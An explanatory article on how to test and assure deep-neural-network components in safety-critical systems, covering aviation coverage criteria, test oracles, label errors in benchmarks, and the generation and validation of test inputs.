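# Testing and assurance of software components built from deep neural networks

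## What is a learning-enabled component, and how is critical software normally tested?

A learning-enabled component (LEC) is a system component whose function was learned from data rather than explicitly programmed. On a taxiing aircraft, an LEC might take a camera image and output the distance between the aircraft and the runway's centreline. In a car, it might mark the pedestrians in a video frame. Nobody knows how to write code that specifies which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so engineers collect examples and use an algorithm to fit a general-purpose function, usually a deep neural network (DNN), to them. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* explains that the examples cannot cover every case, yet people need to know that the vehicle works safely.

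The term "learning-enabled component" (LEC) comes from Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) reported the programme's launch that August. DARPA's official description, *Assured Autonomy*, defines an LEC as a component whose behaviour depends on "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a "learning process". This definition is deliberately broad and includes components that keep learning while in use. Byun's doctoral thesis, *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (2022), grew out of an internship on an Assured Autonomy project. It uses the term for any component that developers trained instead of programming, and concentrates on DNNs that process images. A network that stays fixed between training runs is the simplest case for a tester.

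### A network small enough to read

A DNN is a function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. For a whole layer at once:

h⁽ⁱ⁾ = g(W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾)

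Here h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ denotes the previous layer's activations, W⁽ⁱ⁾ the weights, b⁽ⁱ⁾ the biases, and g the non-linear function. A common choice for g is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Two neurons are enough to compute |x1 − x2|, the distance between two numbers. The first neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2), the second computes ReLU(x2 − x1), and the output is their sum. For the inputs 5 and 2, the activations are 3 and 0, so the output is 3. For 2 and 5, the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is again 3.

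A person picked those weights, but a real DNN has millions or billions of them, and training sets them. Each training example pairs an input with a label, the correct output, which a person usually supplies. Suppose the second neuron's weight in the final sum starts at 0.5 instead of 1. On the inputs 2 and 5, the output is then 1.5, while the label is 3, so the squared error is 2.25. The derivative of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1.5 − 3) × 3 = −9, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, training moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.59, and the output rises to 1.77. Training repeats such steps for all the weights together, over many small batches of examples, until the error stops falling.

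Developers usually split their labelled data into three sets, often in the ratio 8:1:1. They use the training set to update the network's weights, and the validation set to choose among candidate networks and notice overfitting, where a network fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. They keep the test set out of both steps, so that accuracy on it gives an unbiased estimate of how the finished network will do on further data of the same kind. The estimate may not hold for other kinds of data, because all three sets normally come from the same source. If every runway picture was taken on a dry summer afternoon, a high score is no evidence of how the network will do in rain. Byun objects that developers place no further condition on the test set, so nobody can say whether it is adequate. Engineers of safety-critical software, where a failure can kill people, have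 worked on that question for decades.

### Requirements first, then code

Civil aviation has one of the strictest regimes for critical software. Its main software document is DO-178C, completed in 2011 as an update of DO-178B from 1992. Engineers refine requirements into more detailed requirements and then into code, recording at each step which requirement each item comes from. This record, called traceability, lets an inspector follow a piece of code back to the requirement behind it. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe calls a requirement an "actionable specification" if engineers can refine it into a precise relation between inputs and outputs. Such a specification also defines undesired behaviour.

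DO-178C gives little of its own rationale, which Holloway tries to reconstruct in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. Safety analysts first work out everything the software must do for the aircraft to be safe enough, and put it all in the requirements. If the requirements are complete, software that meets them is safe enough, so the software team can concentrate on correctness. This argument depends on the requirements being complete, which DO-178C leaves to other guidance documents.

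Checking correctness takes a test oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an output is correct. Consider how a programmer might write the two-neuron network by hand:

*if x1 > x2 then output x1 − x2, else output x2 − x1*

The requirement "output the distance between the two numbers" supplies the oracle. Suppose the programmer types a plus sign in the "else" part, so that it computes x2 + x1. This defect is a fault, and it may or may not cause a failure, which is a wrong output. The inputs 5 and 2 do not reach the faulty part. The inputs 0 and 5 reach it, but the output, 5, is still correct. The fault shows up only with inputs such as 2 and 5, for which the program outputs 7 instead of 3.

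Nobody can try every input, so testers need a rule for when to stop. A test adequacy criterion defines what a test suite must exercise, and coverage is the share of this that the suite has exercised. Aviation engineers first check that tests exist for every requirement. They then run those tests and measure which parts of the code structure the tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to DO-178B, explains that testing against requirements is not enough because code may do things that no requirement covers, and tests based only on requirements may never exercise that code. When engineers find unexercised code, they have to ask why it is there. According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), usually a requirement is missing or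 the code's behaviour was never specified.

### MC/DC on a small decision

Statement coverage, the weakest structural criterion in common use, requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision, such as the test in an "if", to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) further requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

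Byun illustrates the idea with the decision "a and not b". Three tests satisfy MC/DC:

| Test | a | b | a and not b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | true | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in a and have different outcomes, so a affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for b. The remaining combination, with a false and b true, is unnecessary. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage. But if a programmer forgot b and wrote just "a", the code would pass both tests and fail test 3.

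MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while trying all combinations needs 2ⁿ. With two conditions, the difference is one test. Hayhurst and colleagues report that most logical expressions in five pieces of the most critical airborne software had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 independent conditions would require about 69 billion tests, which would take some 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests.

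DO-178C sets stricter requirements for software whose malfunction could do more harm. *DesCert* (2022) lists the five levels as A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect). Level A software needs MC/DC, level B needs decision coverage, and level C needs statement coverage. Level D needs tests of the high-level requirements but no structural coverage, and level E has no objectives. The official justification for these requirements is thin. Holloway found that the supporting document describes statement coverage only as "deemed satisfactory" for level C. There is slightly more explanation for MC/DC. The committee wanted to explore all the logic in level A software, accepted that this was impractical, and settled on a compromise that drew on hardware testing and experience from three aircraft programmes.

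### How much does coverage tell a tester?

Coverage matters partly because a test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs. Running the faulty code is necessary but not sufficient, since the fault must also disturb the program's state and the disturbance must reach an output, as the inputs 0 and 5 showed. Coverage also matters because people write each branch to carry out some intention derived from the specification. If no test runs a branch, that intention has not been checked, and a tester can read the branch, work out what it was for and write the missing test. Byun identifies this as the justification for structural coverage in hand-written programs.

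Researchers have argued for years about whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They measured fault finding with mutants, copies of a program in which a tool has made one small change. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault finding was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault finding no better than statement coverage did. In the same year, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues compared 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation.

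*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, 2020) reexamines the conflict and argues that holding suite size fixed was a mistake. Testers add tests to increase coverage, so size is part of how coverage comes about, and sorting random suites by size produces comparisons that no real tester faces. I think this weakens the 2014 result without restoring the old confidence.

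The most relevant evidence for aviation comes from *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, in which Gay, Staats and colleagues studied four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA docking example and two parts of an infusion pump. On the avionics systems, test suites generated by a tool to satisfy condition coverage, decision coverage or MC/DC found up to 40.6% fewer faults than random suites of equal size. On the other three systems, the generated suites did better. Coverage worked best as a supplement. Random suites trimmed to a subset with full coverage found up to 13.5% more faults than suites built for coverage from the start. This fits DO-178C, under which tests come from requirements and coverage is used only to check them afterwards.

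A recent replication, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), supports this. It examined about 100,000 tests that 11 large language models wrote for Java code with known bugs. Some coverage measures helped to tell which model's tests would catch real bugs when the models had received a correct version of the code, but coverage became unreliable when the code might already contain the bug. Hayhurst and colleagues note that people who write tests from code tend to take whatever the code outputs as the expected result. This would help explain the finding, because a test with the wrong expected result can miss a bug even when it covers the faulty code.

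### Three difficulties with a DNN

Byun names three features of DNNs that upset these practices, especially when the inputs are images.

The first difficulty is high-dimensional, unstructured data. Someone testing a program that computes |x1 − x2| can divide the inputs into three groups (x1 larger, x2 larger, both equal) and pick values near the borders between them. But a camera image consists of thousands of pixel values that mean nothing individually, and no one can list the groups that matter in terms of pixels.

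The structure of a DNN also makes code coverage less informative. The hand-written distance program contains a decision that a tester can read. The two-neuron network gives the same outputs through multiplication, addition and ReLU, and its behaviour depends on its weights. If one weight changes so that the first neuron computes ReLU(x1 − 0.9x2), the inputs 5 and 2 give 3.2 instead of 3. The program that runs the network is unchanged, and the same tests cover it equally well. Goodloe observes that the branching in such programs is so simple that covering it is easy and means little. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test, but programmers don't write individual neurons to carry out an intention, as they do with decisions in code.

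The remaining difficulty Byun identifies is the development workflow. Programmers mostly change conventional software in increments, so much of the earlier test evidence still applies. DNN developers repeat the cycle of data collection, training and evaluation many times, and can train a completely new network within hours. The new network may differ internally even when its outputs are the same. For example, retraining could swap the roles of the two neurons in the distance network, so an earlier record of what each neuron did would no longer be accurate.

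Byun also compares the two kinds of testing point by point. Four of the rows bear most directly on what a tester does:

| | Traditional software | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Logical | Statistical |
| Test oracle | Logical statements | A separate answer for each example |
| Cause of faults | Human mistakes or a wrong specification | Data, training algorithm, model and other factors |
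| Repair | People fix the bug by hand | Unknown, perhaps retraining |

The faulty plus sign in the distance program is an example of the left-hand column. Testers can check every output against one rule, the error is in one place, and a programmer can correct it without changing the other branch. Byun illustrates the right-hand column with a hypothetical classifier that must tell cats from dogs with 95% accuracy. No single wrong answer violates that requirement, so testers need a well-spread sample of labelled pictures. If the score is too low, they still have to guess whether the problem is in the data, the training or the design of the network.

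Byun's claim that nobody would need an LEC if an automatic oracle existed is too strong as a general rule. Goodloe mentions fuel management, where a learned component might replace a conventional one because it uses less computing power, and ACAS Xu, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions and tells them how to manoeuvre. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write actionable specifications for a learned version and test against them. Perception is harder to specify, and Goodloe's only answer to what would count as a specification of a hummingbird is many gigabytes of pictures.

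## Why are images and text so hard to cover with tests?

Beginners in machine learning often start with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels can take 256 values, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A camera on a taxiing aircraft delivers far more than 784 numbers per frame, so the number of possible images is even larger.

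Almost none of these images show anything recognizable. Setting every pixel at random produces grey static, and a person could repeat this for a lifetime without seeing a digit.

The number of regions a tester has to examine grows exponentially with the number of input variables, which is one form of the curse of dimensionality. Splitting each variable into ten ranges gives 10 regions for one variable, 100 for two and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. Even with only two ranges per pixel, dark and light, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ regions, or about 10²³⁶.

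The pixel distance between two images is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. If a 1 is drawn as a vertical white line on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels from one extreme to the other, but the picture is still a 1. Adding a bar of eight white pixels that extends left from the top of the line changes only those eight pixels, but turns the picture into a 7.

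Many researchers think that realistic images nevertheless lie close to a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The Earth's surface, for example, sits in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude locate any point on it, and any small patch looks flat. For handwritten digits, the dimensions might be slant, stroke thickness and the size of a loop. Byun builds test methods on this idea, using a generative model to learn the surface from examples. The idea remains a hypothesis, and nobody can write a formula for the surface that photographs of runways lie on.

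### Equivalence classes and boundary values

Ordinary programs also have more possible inputs than anyone can try. Suppose the taxiing aircraft has an ordinary program that takes the distance from the centreline, in metres to one decimal place, and picks an action. It does nothing if the distance is 1 metre or less, steers back if it is more than 1 metre but no more than 5, and stops the aircraft if it is more than 5.

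These rules divide the inputs into three equivalence classes, groups whose members the program should treat alike, so a tester can try one value from each, such as 0.5, 3 and 8. Programmers often get borders wrong, so the tester also tries the boundary values 1.0, 1.1, 5.0 and 5.1. If the programmer wrote "less than 1" instead of "up to 1", only the test with 1.0 reveals the fault. Negative distances form another class, invalid inputs that the program should reject.

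For the network that uses the camera image to work out the distance, the tester wants the class of images taken within 1 metre of the centreline. A condition on a single pixel doesn't help, because paint, sunlight or a puddle may make that pixel bright. Conditions on all the pixels together produce too many classes to test (see the numbers above), and nearly all of these classes contain no realistic image. Byun argues, using MNIST, that the meaning of an image arises from many pixels at once, so dividing up the range of each one captures little of it. The tester could instead define the class by its meaning, as "images in which the aircraft is at most 1 metre from the centreline", but a program that could identify those images would already be doing much of the network's job.

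Boundary value testing fails for similar reasons. Numbers are ordered, so a tester can pick neighbouring values, such as 1.0 and 1.1, on either side of a border. Images have no such order. Two pictures taken from the same spot 1 metre from the centreline, one in fog and one at noon, both belong at the border but may have hardly any pixel values in common. With handwritten digits the border may not be sharp, since a badly written figure can look like both a 7 and a 9. A search can find images at which a network's answer changes, but this locates only the network's own border, and the tester needs to know where the border should be.

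Invalid inputs are no easier to define. Byun asks how anyone could write down the precondition that an input is a valid handwritten digit. The network cannot enforce this precondition, because it processes any array of the right size. An ordinary MNIST classifier given an image of static or the letter Q still outputs a digit.

Testers can sort images into classes by conditions they can name, such as rain, dusk or a worn centreline. These classes are usable as long as somebody thinks of the right conditions, but two images in the same class may still differ in an important way that nobody named.

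### A requirement that is only a percentage

Testers normally derive equivalence classes from a specification, but perception tasks rarely have a precise one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a working group that included Airbus, Thales and Renault, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges for certification.

Engineers have to work with vague requirements, such as the one for Byun's cat-and-dog classifier, which must label clear pictures with 95% accuracy. Nobody has defined "clear", and the percentage means little until someone decides which pictures count and how often each kind occurs. For example, a classifier that gets 950 out of 1,000 pictures right meets the requirement whether its 50 mistakes are spread across all kinds of pictures or consist of all 50 black dogs in the set.

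Byun points out that engineers cannot refine this requirement beyond the percentage because a network is too monolithic.

### Would a complete oracle make the network unnecessary?

Byun claims that nobody would need the network if a complete automatic oracle existed. This claim is stronger for perception than for collision avoidance, where it fails. An oracle that gave the right answer for every runway image could replace the network in the aircraft, provided it needed only the information the network has, ran fast enough and used few enough resources.

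An oracle can use more information in simulation than in the real world. A simulator that draws a runway also places the aircraft on it, so it can supply the aircraft's exact distance from the centreline for every image. *MANGO* (2026) uses the same advantage to test robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It automatically builds oracles from the simulator's own functions, which are not available for a robot in a real kitchen. The oracles are logical expressions that testers can reuse for different objects and places.

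However, these oracles work only on simulated scenes. To check how much this matters, *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle and compared a model's answers on the two versions. In 89% of the comparisons, the model was either right on both versions or wrong on both. In the other 11%, it was right on only one, so the simulated test gave a misleading result.

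The assumption about speed can fail too. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to judge videos of robot arms. Each verdict cost about three US cents and took about seven seconds, which is acceptable on a test bench but far too slow for steering an aircraft. Byun's argument therefore rules out a complete oracle that works on real images in real time, but not oracles that do less.

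### Partial oracles

An image's label is the most familiar partial oracle. A correct label exposes any wrong output on that image but gives no information about other images, and labelling them one at a time is expensive.

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, rotating a road image by one degree should hardly change the steering angle. If a network outputs 5 degrees left for the original and 10 degrees right for the rotated copy, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct angle. DeepTest, one of the tools Byun reviews, blurs and rotates existing images to find failures of this kind.

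The relation misses any error that is the same before and after the transformation. If the car should go straight ahead and the network outputs 5 degrees left for both images, the test passes. The tester also has to choose a tolerance, because the correct angle may change slightly with the view. A strict tolerance causes false alarms, and a loose one hides real errors.

Transformations can also change the correct answer. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, warn that metamorphic testing can produce invalid images, which lead to misleading results. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, measured how often a changed output is a real failure. They took questions that vision-language models had answered correctly, edited the images and reworded the text, and collected 148,314 cases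 in which the output no longer matched the reference answer. An automated judge confirmed 81.7% of these as failures. In 14.8%, the edit had changed the correct answer. The rest were mostly invalid or undecided, with some correct answers worded differently. These figures exclude many unsuitable edits that filters had already removed.

Two edits can also change the correct answer together when neither would change it alone. This happened in 8.3% of the cases in which Duan and colleagues had changed both the image and the text.

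Testers can also give the same input to several networks and look for disagreement, which is called differential testing. DeepXplore, also in Byun's review, alters images to make networks disagree as much as possible. If a picture shows one animal and one network outputs "cat" while another outputs "dog", at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

Agreement is weak evidence of correctness. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) cautions that conventional programs which all passed their checks may share hidden defects. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for neural networks on ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It compared GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different mistakes. When both chose the same category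 for a photograph, they were wrong 4.7% of the time, judged by carefully corrected labels. A tester who checked only the photographs on which these two models disagreed would have missed those errors.

### AI models as oracles

Researchers now often ask a vision-language model to decide whether an output is correct. Saurabh and colleagues tested two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,032 simulated robot videos, half successes and half failures. The results depended heavily on the task. When the robot had to move one object near another, the reported precision and recall imply that Gemini passed about 81 of the 141 failed runs. GPT-4.1 passed only about 7 of them, but it rejected about 106 of the 141 successful runs. When the robot had to put something into a container, 98% of the runs GPT-4.1 passed were real successes, and it passed 74% of the successful runs.

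Typical mistakes were passing a robot that had almost finished, or one that put a Coca-Cola can in the basket when told to put in the Pepsi. Both models gave probabilities close to 1 for their verdicts. Confidence was so weakly related to correctness that a tester could not use it to decide which verdicts a person should check.

Narrower questions seem to help. The oracle in *AMIGO* (2026) answers yes-or-no questions about fashion photographs, and a human expert agreed with 476 of 500 answers, though different models used as the oracle disagreed on 9.2% of the answers. Duan and colleagues made the judge's task easier by giving it the original input and its correct answer. The judge decides whether the edited input keeps that answer before it receives the output of the model under test. When people checked samples of the failures it confirmed, they agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them, depending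 on the task and type of failure. But the method only reports failures in which the output changed, so it misses errors where an edit changes the correct answer and the model's output stays the same.

More recent models are not reliable on all images either. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for wrong labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. On ImageNet photographs that classifiers had failed on, 86% of the labels flagged by both models were in fact wrong, and these made up 68% of all the wrong labels. On a sample from ImageNet-A, a separate set of photographs chosen because a classifier had misjudged them, the two models found one of the 14 label errors that a human annotator found. I would not trust an AI oracle's success rate on a new kind of image until someone had checked it against human labels for images of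 that kind.

### When the labels are wrong

Human labels contain errors too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The error rates included 0.15% for MNIST, 2.9% for a set of film reviews, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for a collection of quick sketches. The average was at least 3.3%, since nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

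Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set from scratch and found about twice as many errors, roughly 12%. They also found that 33.3% of the images belong to more than one category and 3.8% to none. Even for labelling, they had to specify which objects count. They first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so they changed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight.

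Networks can learn labeling mistakes. Of the 48,114 images that show something from an ImageNet category, 4,150 have a wrong original label, so a classifier that was always right could score at most 91.4% on the original labels. EVA-02, a large image network, scored 91.3% on them, even though it was wrong on 8.6% of the images according to the corrected labels. It must have matched some of the wrong labels to score that high. Northcutt and colleagues found that this tendency was stronger in larger networks.

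Correcting labels changes the ranking of models more on some test sets than on others. Northcutt and colleagues found no change in the rankings they checked, but calculated that on ImageNet a small network, ResNet-18, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled examples became 6% more common. Volkov and colleagues found that SigLIP trailed DINOv3 by 1.6 percentage points on the original labels but led by 0.2 on the new ones, which accept any category present in the image. When Guo corrected part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, none of the top ten models moved more than two places. The largest shift appears in *RePOPE* (2025), a corrected version of a test that checks whether vision-language models report objects that are not in the picture. Some models with the best original scores dropped to the bottom, because the errors in the original test were unevenly spread and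 favoured some models over others.

Label errors particularly hinder the search for failures, because the images that every network gets wrong are the ones whose labels most need checking. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong according to the original labels. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Only 204 images showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers recognised, which is the kind of failure a tester hopes to find.

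### Language models

The same problems arise when the component is a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. Sorting them by wording works no better than sorting images by pixels, because adding "not" can reverse an instruction, and two requests that share few words can mean the same thing. Testers can use paraphrases as a metamorphic relation, but before filtering, only 78.8% of the automatic rewrites that Duan and colleagues sampled had the same correct answer as the original. Rewriting was especially likely to change the answer for statements about numbers and quantities. Labels are also less dependable, because a question can have several good answers. When Duan and colleagues tested short answers to questions about images, 3.2% of the outputs that differed from the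 reference answers were correct. For a request such as "summarise this report", nobody could list all the acceptable answers in advance.

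## Can new test inputs be generated, and are they valid?

Test generators are programs that make new inputs and search for ones that a network gets wrong. Most published generators produce images for classifiers. They find wrong answers easily, but some of their images are unrecognisable to people, and a developer learns little from a wrong answer on such an image.

### What makes a test input valid?

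Ordinary code can reject an invalid input such as a negative distance, but a digit classifier outputs a digit even for an image of static. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, write the specification of an ordinary component as

S: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ ∪ {e}

A conventional program takes a list of n numbers and returns either a list of m numbers or an error e. It checks the input first, then runs its main logic if the input is valid and returns e if it is not. A DNN computes a function from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ with no error output, so it returns m numbers even when the input is invalid.

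In conventional code, an invalid test input exercises the error handling, which also needs testing. A DNN processes valid and invalid inputs with largely the same neurons, so an invalid input doesn't test any separate behaviour. Someone still has to examine each failure and decide whether it matters.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. The image need not be realistic, so an edited photograph of a dog can look very odd and still be valid if it is recognisable as a dog. Dola and colleagues instead define an input as valid if it fits the distribution of the training data, so an image can meet one standard and fail the other.

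Most generators make small changes to a seed, an existing image with a known label, and assume that the label is still correct for the new image. This assumption can be wrong, as it can in metamorphic testing, so a reported failure can be false even when the new image is valid.

### Changing the pixels of a seed

DeepXplore, which Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) describe in *DeepXplore*, needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It takes a seed that all of them put in the same class, c, and picks one network, j, at random. It then alters the image so that network j stops choosing c while the others continue to. At the same time it tries to activate a neuron, n, that no earlier test has activated, which is meant to make the tests more varied. Both aims go into one objective:

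obj(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c for image x, and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each aim.

Suppose three networks sort pictures into cars and faces. For a picture of a car, their probabilities for "car" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and DeepXplore picks the third network. The unused neuron has an activation of 0.2. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the objective is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.82. If a change to the image lowers the third probability to 0.3 and raises the activation to 0.6, with the other two probabilities unchanged, the objective rises to 1.46. The search has found a test because the third network now outputs "face" while the other two still output "car".

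To find such changes, DeepXplore computes the derivative of the objective with respect to every pixel and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases the objective. Training uses derivatives in a similar way, but it changes the weights and leaves the image fixed.

Unrestricted steps would soon produce noise, so Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change to images. DeepXplore could make the whole image lighter or darker, cover part of it with one small rectangle, or add several tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. From 2,000 seeds, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,996 disagreements for each image network, taking about a second per test on a laptop. It has trouble when the networks are too similar: it found no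 disagreement within 1,000 steps between two copies of a small digit classifier whose training sets differed by one image.

DLFuzz works on a single network. It adds noise to a seed input to make a wrong answer more likely and to activate new neurons, while keeping the result close to the original.

Both tools depend heavily on their seeds. Riccio and Tonella point out that small changes to existing images cannot reach parts of the input space far from every seed. They also argue that faint noise chosen to fool a network resembles an attack more than anything a working camera would record, so these tools are better suited to testing security than normal function.

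### Moving through a latent space

A generative model learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model made of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, such as 20 numbers for a 784-pixel image of a digit, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the list. The space of these lists is called the latent space. The networks are trained to rebuild images accurately and to keep the lists close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so a list drawn at random from that distribution usually decodes into something like a training image.

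This lets testers search among realistic images without writing a formula that defines them. In *SINVAD* (2020), Kang, Feldt and Yoo search the latent space instead of the pixels. Their tool adds a random number to one element of a latent vector, decodes the result and runs the network under test on the new image. It favours changes that make a wrong answer more likely, or that produce activations unlike those from the training data. Changing one element can alter a whole stroke of a digit, which would otherwise take coordinated changes to many pixels.

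Byun's generator uses the same idea. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) treats the manifold as a search space and illustrates the method with the simplest search, drawing points at random and decoding them. A tester can then relate regions of the manifold to the network's performance and see where its failures cluster. A random point has no seed input to supply its label, so the label must come from another source, such as a generative model that can produce inputs of a requested class. Later tools, such as CIT4DNN, choose combinations of latent values systematically.

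Feature Perturbations, another tool in this family, alters the output of a generative model's early layers, which control large-scale features of the image. Unlike Sinvad, it keeps the model's activations within the range they had during training.

Latent-space search can produce images far from any seed, but their labels are less certain. With images of digits, for example, a path through the latent space from a 5 to a 3 passes through shapes that could be either.

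### Editing a model of the domain

DeepJanus, an earlier tool by Riccio and Tonella, uses a human-written description of the domain. For handwritten digits, it converts the pixels into a vector drawing, in which a few control points define the curves. It then moves the control points and turns the drawing back into pixels. The result is always a pen-like line on a black background, as in MNIST. The tool searches for varied inputs near the border where the network's answer changes.

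The same approach works for roads in a driving simulator, where a few parameters describe the bends. It fails where nobody has a good description of the inputs, and Riccio and Tonella found none for ImageNet photographs.

### Using a VAE to judge validity

Checking thousands of generated images by hand would cancel much of the effort saved by generating them, so researchers have tried to automate the check. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs unfamiliar images much less accurately than images that resemble its training examples. A validator can therefore compare each generated image with its reconstruction and reject the image if the difference exceeds a threshold, though the threshold is difficult to choose.

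Dola and colleagues use a second dataset as a sample of invalid inputs. For MNIST digits, they chose Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Their VAE gives the probability of recovering the original image, which should be high for digits and low for clothes. They try many thresholds on this probability and keep the one with the best F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that are digits) and recall (the share of digits accepted). For example, a threshold that accepted 98 of 100 digits and 4 of 100 clothing pictures would have a precision of 98/102, a recall of 98/100 and an F-measure of 0.97. They would keep it over a looser threshold that accepted all the digits and 20 clothing pictures, which would have an F-measure of 0.91. Their validator reached an F-measure of 0.99 on MNIST and 0.94 on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from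 street photographs.

SelfOracle, originally an anomaly detector for self-driving cars, does not require invalid examples. It fits a gamma distribution to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training images. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms and uses the distribution to find the corresponding error threshold. At a rate of 0.01%, the validator should reject about one in 10,000 images similar to those in the training set.

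Neither threshold marks the point where a digit becomes unreadable. The first separates digits from shirts, but a badly smudged 5 is neither a clean digit nor a shirt. The second separates common reconstruction errors from rare ones, whatever their cause.

### How many generated tests are invalid?

Dola and colleagues applied their validator to tests generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which adapts a method for exploring paths through ordinary programs. They used four digit classifiers and four house-number classifiers. On average, the validator judged 42% of the tests invalid.

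The rejection rates behind the average vary widely. The validator rejected every input DeepConcolic generated. On MNIST, it rejected more than 90% of DeepXplore's images with one rectangle but fewer than 1% of those with tiny black rectangles, probably because black patches hardly show on a black background. For DLFuzz, the rejection rate was between 36% and 46% on three of the digit classifiers and below 1% on the fourth.

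Invalid tests can also make a test suite look more thorough. In one example, 100 valid DeepXplore images activated 36 of the 52 neurons in a small digit classifier, a neuron coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 invalid images raised this to 42 neurons, a coverage of 0.808.

Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favoured images the VAE could rebuild, and discarded images whose probability fell below the threshold. The number of valid tests rose 5.6-fold on digits and 1.6-fold on house numbers, and the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, they used the same VAE to guide the search and to check its results. When they repeated the first experiment with PixelCNN++, a different kind of generative model, it rejected all of DLFuzz's digits for all four classifiers. A figure such as 42% therefore depends heavily on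 the validator.

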